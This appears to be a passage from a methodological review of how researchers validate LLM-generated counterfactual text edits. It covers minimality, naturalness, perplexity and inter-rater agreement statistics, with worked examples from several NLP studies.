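The researchers who edited papers instead asked experts directly whether each edit was minimal. They wanted edits that damaged a paper's soundness, meaning how well its results support its claims, while leaving properties such as its clarity and novelty alone. Many of these edits were tiny. One changed a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed from it. Three postgraduate researchers in language technology saw the edited papers with the changes highlighted and judged 92 edits from 10 papers on three criteria:

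| Criterion | Edits that passed | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| The edit damages the paper's soundness | 90.2% | 0.20 |
| The edit is plausible | 91.3% | 0.62 |
| The edit is minimal | 79.4% | 0.57 |

(The 88% for correctness mentioned earlier refers to the planned change to the paper's argument, before GPT-4o-mini wrote it into the text.)

Edits failed the minimality criterion most often. Between 61% and 79% of the edits met all three criteria, depending on how the failures overlap, so the 90.2% figure alone makes the set look much cleaner than it is. The experts agreed more about whether an edit was minimal than about whether it damaged the paper. Adding the word "significant", for instance, divided them because it can be a statistical claim or just mean "large".

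*Automatic Reviewers* also controls for the amount of rewriting. Another model made edits that should not affect soundness, such as turning active sentences into passive ones or American spelling into British. These changed somewhat more text than the damaging edits did, with an average edit distance of 771 against 579. AI systems then reviewed all the versions. Even the harmless edits changed the reviews a lot. On average, only 27% to 57% of the statements in the reviews of an original and its harmlessly edited version appeared in both, depending on the system. No system reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones. Without the harmless edits, it would have been easy to mistake the effect of rewriting in general for an effect of bad reasoning.

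A researcher studying the service concept could do the same by having the LLM reword reviews without changing any opinion, then subtracting the average change in $f$ that this causes. This removes the effect of rewording, but it neither removes nor reveals other off-target changes, such as a service edit that also makes the review more negative about the food.

### When other things should change

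The ideal described so far, an edit that changes only the target concept, suits a study of the concept's direct effect but not of its total effect.

Toker and colleagues built their datasets from explicit equations, which makes the difference easy to see. In their CV data, the total effect of gender on a candidate's true quality rating is 0.369, measured by adding up how much the probabilities of the three possible ratings change. If education stays fixed, the effect is zero. (A model that reads the CVs might still react to the stated gender, and an edit that holds education fixed is the way to find out.)

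In the data on violence against nurses, being male directly adds 0.5 to the score that determines whether a nurse experiences violence. It also affects the nurse's department, licence and seniority, which together add about another 0.15, before the equations round the score to a category. An edit that changed only the gender would therefore miss about a quarter of the total effect.

In one pair of interviews from these data, the original describes James, a male nurse who works in psychiatry, and the counterfactual describes a female nurse who works in intensive care. A rater told to reject any edit that changed something besides gender would reject this one, but the move to intensive care follows from the equations. The edit also changed the nurse's training history, which the equations didn't call for, since both nurses hold the same licence. James first trained as a registered nurse and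 then became a licensed practical nurse, a less qualified role, whereas the woman trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start.

### Four prompts for the same edit

Toker and colleagues also tested ways of telling an LLM which changes to allow. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit CVs with four different prompts and compared the concept effects with reference effects. To get the reference effects, they changed a concept in the equations, worked out what else would change, and had GPT-4o write a new CV with the new values.

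The prompts differ in how they treat confounders and mediators. A confounder influences both the target concept and the text, as age does when the target is education, so it should stay fixed. A mediator passes on the target's influence, as work experience does when education affects it, so it should be free to change. The table gives averages over three models trained to rate the CVs. Error is the distance from the reference effects (lower is better). Order is how often the edits correctly showed which of two changes had the larger effect on a rating's probability (higher is better, and guessing would score about 0.5).

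| Prompt | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only Change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Toker and colleagues write that "Mediators and Confounders" did best, and they use it in the rest of their experiments. But "Fix All" has better averages in their results and also beats it on both measures for each of the three models. This seems to support strict minimality, since they describe "Fix All" as telling the LLM to keep every other concept fixed.

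The prompts they print suggest otherwise. The "Fix All" prompt lists the concepts in the CV with a note that some may need adjusting to stay consistent with the change, and it contains no instruction to keep them fixed. The instruction to leave everything else unchanged is in the "Only Change" prompt, which had the worst averages. If the printed prompts are the ones they used, strict minimality did worst and a general permission to adjust other concepts did best, as one would expect when the reference is a total effect. The differences are small, though, and come from one dataset and one editing model, so they are weak evidence for any particular wording.

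Gat and colleagues found that LLM edits gave better estimates on CEBaB than similar existing reviews did. Toker and colleagues found the reverse on their own data, where the average error was 0.55 for LLM edits and 0.34 for the best method of finding similar texts. They argue that LLMs do well on CEBaB because its reference texts are human edits, and both people and LLMs change as little as they can. If so, the CEBaB result partly measures how well an LLM imitates a human editor. The reversal could also have arisen because Toker and colleagues' texts are much longer than CEBaB's restaurant reviews, or because their similar texts came from the same equations and writing model as the references, while a different model made the edits.

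Before anyone rates the edits, the researcher should write down which effect the study aims to measure and list the properties that may change along with the target. For the total effect of a nurse's gender, the list would include department, licence and seniority, but not age, race or an unexplained change in training. Raters can then mark each difference they find as allowed or not. For the direct effect, the list is empty, so raters should also reject the move to intensive care.

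## Naturalness: whether the edited text reads like real text

Papers use "naturalness" and "fluency" for at least four things. Grammatical fluency means the sentences are well formed. Coherence means they make sense together. Fit to the genre means the text resembles others of its kind, such as restaurant reviews. Plausibility, the most demanding, means the same writer could have produced the edited text in a world where only the target concept and its consequences were different.

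The table shows invented edits of the earlier review ("The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. Our waiter was friendly and quick."). Each edit is meant to make the review describe bad service.

| Edited text | Problem |
|---|---|
| The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. Our waiter was rude and slow, and his kindness made our evening. | Grammatical but incoherent |
| The establishment serves excellent pasta in a quiet room. Management should address the rudeness and slowness of waiting staff. | Coherent, but reads like an inspector's report |
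| excellent pasta, quiet room, waiter rude n slow | Ungrammatical, but typical of real reviews |
| I have run restaurants for thirty years. The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet, but our waiter was rude and slow. | A believable review, but bad service doesn't explain the writer's new career |

A rater asked only about grammar would reject the third edit and pass the other three. If the original reviews are full of typos and the LLM corrects them, the edited reviews will score better on grammar than the originals but look less like real reviews.

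### Undefined ratings

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, complain that researchers often define these ratings loosely or not at all. Many studies ask whether a text "reads like good English", a phrase from machine-translation research in the 1990s. One study they cite asked about plausibility "mainly in terms of grammar and comprehension", while another asked whether an edited film review was still a film review. The two studies' scores aren't comparable, even though both are supposed to measure plausibility.

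One of their two definitions says that a fluent text has correct grammar, spelling and capitalization, uses terms and names in the usual way, has no unfinished sentences and is "intuitively acceptable". It adapts a 2006 definition but drops the requirement that a native speaker be able to make sense of the text, which brings the rating closer to grammar alone.

Their definition of plausibility starts from a formal idea, that the edited text $x'$ should look like a draw from the real texts with the target label $y^+$:

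$$x' \sim p(x \mid y^+).$$

Under this definition, raters judge whether the text resembles real examples, has the sentiment of the target class and uses its new words in a way that fits the field. This is clearer than most earlier wordings, but it combines fit to the genre with whether the label flipped. It isn't obvious how to score a sentence in perfect central-bank prose that takes the wrong position on interest rates. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the label separately. The definition also doesn't cover whether the same writer could have produced both the original and the edited text.

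Dobiczek and colleagues tried their definitions on sentences from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Three older generators edited the sentences to sound more hawkish (favouring tighter policy), more dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. Native English speakers recruited online rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. Central bank employees rated the fluency and plausibility of edits to five of those sentences.

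| Generator | Fluency, online raters | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

The experts ranked Polyjuice above RELITC on plausibility, though with only five sentences this could easily be chance. But all three generators scored lower on plausibility than on fluency. For example, RELITC changed "the expansion in economic activity is still robust" to "the impact of the response is still robust". The grammar is fine, but one expert called the content "not clear at all".

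### LIBERTy's human validation

Toker and colleagues kept several of these judgements separate when they validated LIBERTy, their set of synthetic texts. Thirteen graduates fluent in English rated 349 single texts and 312 pairs. In each single text, they looked for the concept values that GPT-4o had been told to include, whether stated or implied. They also scored the text from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance (for example, whether it looked like a personal statement) and consistency with itself and with outside facts. They scored the pairs for plausibility, based on the question about the same person in parallel worlds.

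| Texts | Concept values found | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | Consistency | Plausibility of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 97.9% | 4.75 | 4.72 | 4.80 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Disease detection | 100% | 4.88 | 4.90 | 4.68 | 4.92 | 4.62 |
| CV screening | 84.7% | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.92 | 4.07 |
| Average | 94.2% | 4.79 | 4.85 | 4.77 | 4.92 | 4.44 |

The CVs scored highest for fluency but lowest for concept values and plausibility, so a study that measured only fluency would have ranked them best of the three sets. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts such as race as it writes. If the raters looked for about eight concepts in each CV, they failed to find just over one per CV on average.

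The averages also don't show how many pairs failed. A mean of 4.07 could come from nearly all pairs scoring 4, or from about 77% scoring 5 and 23% scoring 1. The share of pairs below a stated score would be more useful to a researcher deciding whether to trust the set. Toker and colleagues also report no ratings of real personal statements or forum posts, so it's hard to say how close 4.85 is to what human writing would get.

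Part of the high plausibility comes from how they built the texts. They needed GPT-4o to always give the same output for the same input, but the setting that does this made its texts generic and repetitive. So they gave it a persona (such as a job, hobbies and motivations) and a template. For the medical posts and CVs, the templates came from real Reddit posts and personal statements. The persona and template stayed the same within each pair, so the two texts sound like the same writer.

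Toker and colleagues argue that their benchmark doesn't depend on human validation of whether the texts seem natural. It tests whether an explanation method correctly predicts how a model's output changes between two texts, and they can measure that change exactly by running the model on both.

This argument holds for naturalness, as long as the question is which explanation method best describes a model's behaviour on these texts. It is less convincing when the texts don't show the concept's value. Suppose an edit changes the applicant's gender, but neither the original CV nor the edited one reveals it. The model can't detect the change, so the measured effect may be close to zero. An explanation method that correctly predicts how the model reacts to a stated gender would then get a lower score.

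Missing values also affect Toker and colleagues' comparison of each model's sensitivity to a concept with the true effect. The true effect comes from the equations behind the data, so it stays the same when GPT-4o leaves a value out of the text. For age in the CV data, the true effect is 0.913, while the three models trained on the data reached between 0.503 and 0.613. Toker and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that ordinary training doesn't teach models the causal structure of the data. The gap for the CVs could also arise because some texts don't reveal the applicant's age.

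The argument also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how a model treats real applicants. Toker and colleagues reply that LLMs write a growing share of real text. That is a fair point about CVs, but applicants who use an LLM presumably check that the CV mentions their work experience.

### Two smaller studies

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), an older study, shows what a rating instruction can miss. A small language model masked the words that mattered most to the label and filled the gaps with new ones. Four PhD students rated these edits, human edits and edits from an earlier method, MiCE, without knowing the source of each. Two students rated 50 film reviews and two rated 50 inference pairs. A text earned the top naturalness score of 5 if it "aligns with the style, tone, and grammar of real-world examples".

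On film reviews, human edits averaged 4.36 for naturalness, CREST edits 3.44 and MiCE edits 2.29. On natural language inference, all three averaged between 4.71 and 4.90, probably because an edit is less likely to sound odd in a sentence of only seven or eight words.

The instruction covers grammar and genre but not coherence. CREST edited a review that praised a scene of physicists playing badminton, and the edited text ended with "I watched the zombies and thought they waited for Robbins to retrieve the junkie". This edit came from a version of CREST that changed fewer words than the one the students rated. A rater who followed the instruction literally could give that sentence a decent score.

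In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), three participants used a 6-point scale to score edits made by iFlip, the paper's feedback method, and by two other methods.

| Method | Completeness | Satisfaction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

Feasibility is the closest of these to naturalness, but its definition asks whether the edit offers "practical, realistic, and actionable" steps. That suits advice on getting a loan much better than a news report about baseball. Each method's three scores are also close together, which suggests that participants may have been giving their overall impression three times. The large gap between iFlip and the other methods doesn't establish that iFlip's edits read more like real news. Wang and colleagues measured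 fluency with perplexity, an automatic metric.

### Why low perplexity is a poor substitute

Perplexity measures how well a language model can predict a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Researchers often treat a lower figure as better.

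On film reviews, CREST's edits had a perplexity of 50.69 under GPT-2, compared with 72.89 for the human edits and 66.51 for the original reviews. By this measure, CREST's edits were more fluent than both the human edits and the originals, but the students found them clearly less natural than the human edits.

A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so another language model can usually predict the result easily. People mention things that are hard to guess. "Gnocchi like my nan's, waiter like my ex" sounds more like a person than "The food was great and the service was great and the staff were great", even though the first would have a high perplexity and the second a low one.

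The financial texts show the same mismatch. PPLM had the lowest perplexity (37) and the worst fluency ratings, while RELITC had the highest perplexity (101) and the best ratings. PPLM had an advantage because it uses GPT-2 to keep its text fluent, and a version of GPT-2 also calculated the perplexity. But when Dobiczek and colleagues recalculated it with OPT, a model from a different family, PPLM's perplexity was still by far the lowest. PPLM also stops at a fixed length, often in the middle of a sentence. Perplexity averages over the tokens that are present, so an unfinished sentence needn't raise it.

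Across all the edits the online raters scored, fluency barely correlated with perplexity (−0.06) and correlated weakly with edit distance (−0.21). Edits that changed less read slightly better, probably because they left more of the human sentence in place. A good fluency score can therefore partly reflect how little the generator changed.

The edited text's perplexity divided by the original's is a more useful figure. This ratio averaged 0.78 for PPLM and 1.80 and 1.67 for the other two generators. Edits with ratios far from 1 in either direction are worth reading, though a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the text is natural.

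### When naturalness matters for internal representations

A model's activations depend on spelling, register and odd phrasing as well as on the target concept. Odd text distorts a comparison between two sets of texts mainly when one set is odder than the other.

Suppose that a researcher takes real reviews that praise the service, has an LLM make the service bad in each, and computes a service direction from the average difference in activations. Let $c$ be the part of the difference that comes from the service and $o$ the average shift that comes from the LLM's unnatural phrasing. Only the negative texts contain that phrasing, so the direction is

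$$v = c - o.$$

If the researcher also starts from an equal number of real complaints and has the LLM make the service good, half of the texts on each side are edits. The shift then cancels out, provided that the LLM's edits are equally odd in both directions. LIBERTy gets a similar benefit because GPT-4o wrote both texts in every pair. But the model may still process odd texts differently from real ones, so the direction may not work on real reviews even if both sides are equally odd.

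For this purpose, raters should score the originals as well as the edits. If both average 3.4, the direction is at less risk than if the originals average 4.4 and the edits 3.4.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a useful contrast because its texts are newly generated rather than edited from existing ones. It tests methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and for steering the model towards them. GPT-4o-mini produces texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by answering randomly chosen instructions and working the concept into each answer. The instruction may have nothing to do with bridges, so some answers are likely to be strained. That can be acceptable in a detection test, since a good detector should find the concept even where it doesn't belong.

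The bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those without it, in response to different instructions. A direction computed from the difference between the two sets may therefore partly separate GPT-4o-mini's style from Gemma's.

Some results fit this worry. A detector that used only word counts, not activations, scored 0.914, where the score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it. The best method, which used the difference between average activations, scored 0.942. Wu and colleagues say that the word counter exploits "statistical biases inherent in LLM-generated data". It presumably also benefits from words like "bridge", which are legitimate evidence of the concept. The test set makes it harder to rely on style alone because it includes texts in which GPT-4o-mini used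 a related word in a different sense.

The paper's main text mentions no human check of the generated texts. It treats the labels as ground truth because GPT-4o-mini was told to include the concept, but the CVs in LIBERTy show that a stronger model can omit what it was told to include. Asking raters whether the concept is present would test those labels, but it wouldn't reveal the difference in writers, since each text could look normal by itself.

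Researchers can check counterfactual edits by training a word-count classifier to distinguish edited complaints about service from real ones. Both sets have the same service label, so if the classifier can separate them, it must be using some other difference. Raters can start by examining the words it relies on.

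## How far raters agree, and what agreement shows

A failure rate may depend on who rated the edits. To find out how much, researchers have two or more people judge the same edits and report how far they agree. Agreement shows that the raters answered consistently, but not that they were right, since they can make the same mistake.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their answers to item $i$, out of $N$ items, then

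$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i = b_i].$$

This is easy to read, but two people who answer yes or no by tossing a coin will agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ be the shares of items to which the two raters give answer $c$. Then

$$p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

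Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For labels, a difference is simply 0 or 1. For scores, it is often the square of the gap. Alpha works with any number of raters, and they needn't all rate every item, which is why *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) used it for raters who each saw only some of the questions.

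The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two raters' scores, in points on the scale:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i - b_i|.$$

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the label flipped, percent agreement and kappa together are enough if the same two people judged every edit. With more raters or missing ratings, alpha is the better choice. For naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5, percent agreement is too crude because it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Alpha and the mean absolute difference both reflect the size of the disagreement.

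The mean absolute difference doesn't correct for chance agreement, though. Two people who pick scores from 1 to 5 at random differ by 1.6 points on average. In the study where PhD students rated edited film reviews and inference pairs, the researchers rescaled the difference so that 1 means identical scores and 0 means the largest possible gap. They got 0.77 for film reviews, which is less impressive than it sounds because random scores would average 0.60.

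### When nearly all the edits are good

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 edits made the service bad. They both accept 90 edits, both reject 2 and split over 8, with each rater rejecting 4 that the other accepts. They agree on 92%. Each accepts 94 edits, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29.$$

Now suppose that half the edits are bad. The raters both accept 46, both reject 46 and again disagree on 8, with each rater accepting 4 that the other rejects. They still agree on 92%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.84.

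The raters disagree equally often in both cases, but the first case gives much less reason to trust their rejections. In the first case, each rater rejected six edits, and they had only two rejections in common. In the second, each rejected 50, and they had 46 in common.

The table adds a case in which a careful rater rejects six edits and a careless one accepts every edit. It also includes PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two statistics that researchers use in place of kappa.

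| | Nearly all edits good | Half the edits bad | One rater accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Share of rejections that the other rater also made | 33% | 92% | 0% |

Several papers call the low kappa a paradox and look for another statistic. *RupeeBias* (2026), whose validators accepted nearly all of a set of translations into Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), reports PABAK, which for $k$ possible answers is

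$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{k\,p_o - 1}{k - 1}.$$

This is percent agreement on a different scale, so it can't distinguish the first two cases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 in some subsets where one annotator always gave the same answer, alongside AC1 and percent agreement. For yes-or-no answers, AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items that the raters accept. When $q$ is above 0.5, that estimate shrinks as the raters accept more items, which helps explain why the case with the careless rater has the highest AC1 of the three in the table.

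The low kappa correctly reflects a lack of evidence that the raters can pick out bad edits. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, scores for the form of 28 summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if one rater gave the second-best score to two summaries, the other gave it to four different ones, and all other scores were the top score. Both raters could be right that nearly all the summaries were good, but they would not have agreed on any of the weaker ones.

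Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the raters in the first case had agreed on four rejections instead of two, and still disagreed on eight items, kappa would have been 0.46. The four counts (both accept, both reject, only the first rejects, only the second rejects) are the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

Another remedy is to give the raters more bad items. To check an LLM judge against a person, *Edit Recommendation* (2026) sampled 50 items that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The judge and the person agreed on 93 of the 100, for a kappa of 0.86. Researchers could sample counterfactual edits the same way, or add control items that they know are bad. To estimate the failure rate, they would still need to draw a random sample or weight the balanced sample to match the real proportions.

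### The context-flip study

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether language models change their choice when new facts make the usual safe option harmful. For example, waiting is normally a sensible response to odd activity on a file server, but not if malicious software is encrypting the files. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a short "situational update" for each of 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from PacifAIst, a safety benchmark. Each update was meant to make a different option the best one. When models had chosen the right option at first, they kept that option after the update in 32.4% of cases, on average across 12 models.

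If an update doesn't change the best option, a model that correctly keeps its answer counts as a failure. Two annotators therefore independently checked 88 of the 351 items. Choi and Kwon drew the sample at random within groups, so that each dilemma type and severity level was represented proportionally.

The annotators first judged whether each update was plausible, meaning that it fitted the original scenario and required no impossible facts. Both accepted all 88. Chance agreement is then 1, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The unanimous approval is evidence in itself, as Choi and Kwon treat it, provided that the annotators would have noticed an implausible update. The paper describes no control items that could have shown whether they would, and the instructions also told them to accept updates that were awkward but interpretable.

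The raters then judged whether the new answer had plausibly become the best choice. This is confirmatory labelling, because they saw which answer the update was supposed to favour. They agreed on 84 items (95.5%). Choi and Kwon report a kappa of 0.807 and call it near-perfect.

A third person settled the four disagreements using the annotators' notes, accepting one item and rejecting three. The appendix lists these items by name, along with two that both annotators had rejected. In total, five items were invalid and 83 were valid (94.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.3% to 97.5%).

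These counts don't give a kappa of 0.807. If both annotators rejected two items, one of them alone rejected one and the other alone rejected three, then both accepted 82, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.955 - 0.913}{1 - 0.913} \approx 0.48.$$

A kappa of 0.807 with the same four disagreements would require the annotators to have rejected ten items together. That would leave only 75 valid items, which contradicts the named list, so the error is probably in the kappa. The flip rate of 94.3% is unaffected, but the annotators agreed much less about which flips had failed than "near-perfect" suggests. They agreed on two of the six items that at least one of them rejected.

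Leaving out the five invalid items changes each model's result by less than 0.3 percentage points. But these are only the invalid items found in the sample. If the other 263 items are invalid at the same rate, they include about 15 more.

### Published figures side by side

The table gives agreement figures from studies of edited texts.

| Study | What people judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
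| Wang and colleagues | Label of the edited text | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 |
| Choi and Kwon | Whether the new answer became the best one | Cohen's kappa | 0.807 as printed, 0.48 from the counts |
| *Automatic Reviewers* | Whether the edit damaged soundness | Goldstein's S | 0.20 |
| *Automatic Reviewers* | Whether the edit was plausible | Goldstein's S | 0.62 |
| *Automatic Reviewers* | Whether the edit was minimal | Goldstein's S | 0.57 |
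| Toker and colleagues | Unclear (see below) | Not named | 0.91 |
| Toker and colleagues | Text quality and plausibility, 1 to 5 | Mean absolute difference | 0.50 points |
| *iFlip* | Completeness, 1 to 6 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 |
| *iFlip* | Satisfaction and feasibility, 1 to 6 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 for each |
| The study with PhD students | Validity and naturalness of film reviews, 1 to 5 | Rescaled mean absolute difference | 0.77 |

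It isn't clear what the 0.91 agreement figure covers. Toker and colleagues write in the body of the paper that it is the average "across all dimensions", but the caption of their results table says it covers only whether raters found each concept in the text. The caption doesn't seem to fit the disease data, where the figure is 0.92 even though raters found 100% of the concept values. If they were asked only whether they found each value, they should have agreed every time. Perhaps they also had to say whether the text stated a value or implied it.

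Ranking the studies by these numbers would be a mistake. Goldstein's S has the same formula as PABAK, so for a yes-or-no question 0.62 means that two raters agreed 81% of the time, and 0.20 means 60%. The same 81% could give a much lower kappa if nearly all the answers were yes. Different measures can also give very different figures for the same set of ratings. In *IDEA* (2026), on decision-making by language models, pairs of annotators agreed 84.2% of the time, all annotators agreed on 67.3% of items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71.

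The choice of items also affects alpha. Participants in *iFlip* rated edits from three methods, one of which scored about two points above the others on a six-point scale. Alpha measures raters' disagreement relative to the spread of all the ratings, so a gap that large raises alpha even if the raters agree on little except which method is best. The same raters would probably have had a lower alpha on a set of uniformly good edits.

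*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics, recommends relative comparisons over absolute ones. The safest comparison is between questions within one study. In *RFEval* (2026), people read a language model's reasoning and judged which position it took and whether it identified a planted flaw. Kappa was 0.92 for the position and 0.70 for the flaw, which suggests flaws were harder to judge.

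### Careless raters and ambiguous edits

Two raters may disagree because one wasn't paying attention, or because the edit can be read two ways. Some people read "Our waiter was quick, if not exactly warm" as describing bad service, while others think it describes good service. More careful raters would fix only the disagreements caused by inattention.

The pattern of disagreements helps to distinguish a rater who answers at random from edits that are ambiguous. The 8 splits in the first example above could come from one rater who tossed a coin for 16 of the 100 edits, since a coin toss disagrees with a yes-or-no answer half the time. But nearly all the edits were good, so almost every split would then be an edit that she rejected and her colleague accepted. If each rater instead rejected four edits that the other accepted, ambiguous edits would be the better explanation. With three or more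 raters, the researcher can also see whether the same person is usually outvoted.

Control items and repeated items provide more direct evidence of whether a rater is careless. A careless rater will miss some obvious failures and may answer differently when the same edit comes up again. A careful rater with unusually high standards will often be outvoted too, but she will get the control items right and answer repeated items consistently.

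If ambiguity causes disagreement, raters should disagree mostly on borderline items. In *IDEA*, agreement was 91.4% on clear cases, and annotators disagreed mainly on items close to "Equal". The LLM judge in *Edit Recommendation* voted three times on each item. The human rater agreed with it on 95% of the items where its votes were unanimous but on only two of the four where they were split, though four items are too few to show much.

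Raters' comments can also show why they disagreed. The annotators who judged the edits in *Automatic Reviewers* had first checked an LLM's summaries of the papers' claims against passages the LLM had quoted in support. In 56% of the disagreements, at least one annotator had noted that the LLM picked the wrong passage. Some annotators had apparently judged the summary against that passage, and others against more of the paper. The researchers changed the prompt as a result, and they could not have known to do this from the agreement score of 0.37.

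Ambiguity does not always explain low agreement. In *But what is your honest answer?*, raters ranked answers by how manipulative they were (alpha 0.20) and judged their correctness (alpha 0.12). Leaving out four categories of question that the researchers considered ambiguous raised the alphas only to 0.23 and 0.17, a change well within the margin of error.

### Combining the ratings

When raters disagree, the researcher needs a rule for deciding which edits failed. The table applies four rules to the 88 answers on flip correctness that Choi and Kwon collected.

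| Rule | Failed edits | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must reject the edit | 2 | 2.3% |
| Average of the two annotators' rates | 4 | 4.5% |
| A third person settles the splits | 5 | 5.7% |
| Either annotator can reject the edit | 6 | 6.8% |

The same answers give a failure rate three times as high under the strictest rule as under the most lenient. With two raters, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement, so someone has to adjudicate. Here the adjudicator sided with the same annotator all four times, so the final verdicts are identical to that annotator's. This could easily happen by chance with four items, but it shows how much can depend on one person's judgement. Adjudicators also usually see only the disagreements, so they won't catch an error that both raters made.

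Raters can resolve their disagreements by discussion, without an adjudicator, but the more confident rater may prevail. Researchers should calculate agreement before any discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* and *RupeeBias* do.

A majority vote among three or more raters is cheap and reduces the effect of isolated slips, but it handles ambiguous edits less well. Suppose that 80 of 100 edits are clearly good and that 40% of readers would reject each of the other 20. With three raters per edit, the majority rejects about 7 of those 20 on average. With a very large panel, the majority would accept all 20, and the reported failure rate would fall to 0% even though many readers would reject each of them. The share of individual votes that are rejections averages 8% for a panel of any size.

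To calculate that average, the researcher has to keep every rater's answer. *Deriving Strategic Market Insights with Large Language Models* (2025) left disagreements over 500 counterfactuals based on financial headlines unresolved, because the goal was to measure how well an LLM judge matched the raters on average. A researcher studying concept effects also needs the individual answers to see whether the effect differs between edits that every rater accepted and edits that divided them. If the service effect is −0.30 on the first group and −0.05 on the second, the average effect depends heavily on how many ambiguous edits the LLM wrote.

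## Experts, crowdworkers and language models as raters

Two raters can agree on every edit because both are good at spotting failures or because neither can spot any, so it helps to know who the raters are. Hardly anyone has compared experts and crowdworkers on the same counterfactual edits, and the studies that are easy to find make only part of this comparison. In the study of central-bank sentences by Dobiczek and colleagues, online raters and bank employees ranked the three generators in the same order for fluency, but the employees' average scores were spread almost three times as widely. The employees may have been better at telling good edits from bad ones. But they rated only five sentences, while the online raters' averages cover 100, and those five may have been unusual.

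The rest of the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

### Teachers and crowdworkers rating stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared three English teachers with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups rated 200 human-written stories and 200 that GPT-2 wrote from the same prompts, scoring grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for two of these four criteria. The ranges come from three groups of workers who did the same task on different days.

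| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The workers and teachers differed most clearly on relevance. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them about as relevant as one group of workers rated the human stories, while the teachers' ratings of the two kinds differed by 1.28 points. On coherence, the workers gave GPT-2's stories 3.82, close to the teachers' 3.73. The text of the paper gives the workers' score as 4.11, which is a score for human stories, and this makes them look more lenient than they were.

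Expertise may not explain all of the difference between the teachers' and workers' ratings. The teachers rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they had a standard to compare with. The workers in the top row had no such standard, because nobody could take part in more than one experiment. When workers saw a human story beside each GPT-2 story, the gaps they reported between the two rose to about two thirds of the teachers' on both coherence and relevance. Having a group of workers rate the human stories first would have shown how much of the remaining third comes from being a teacher.

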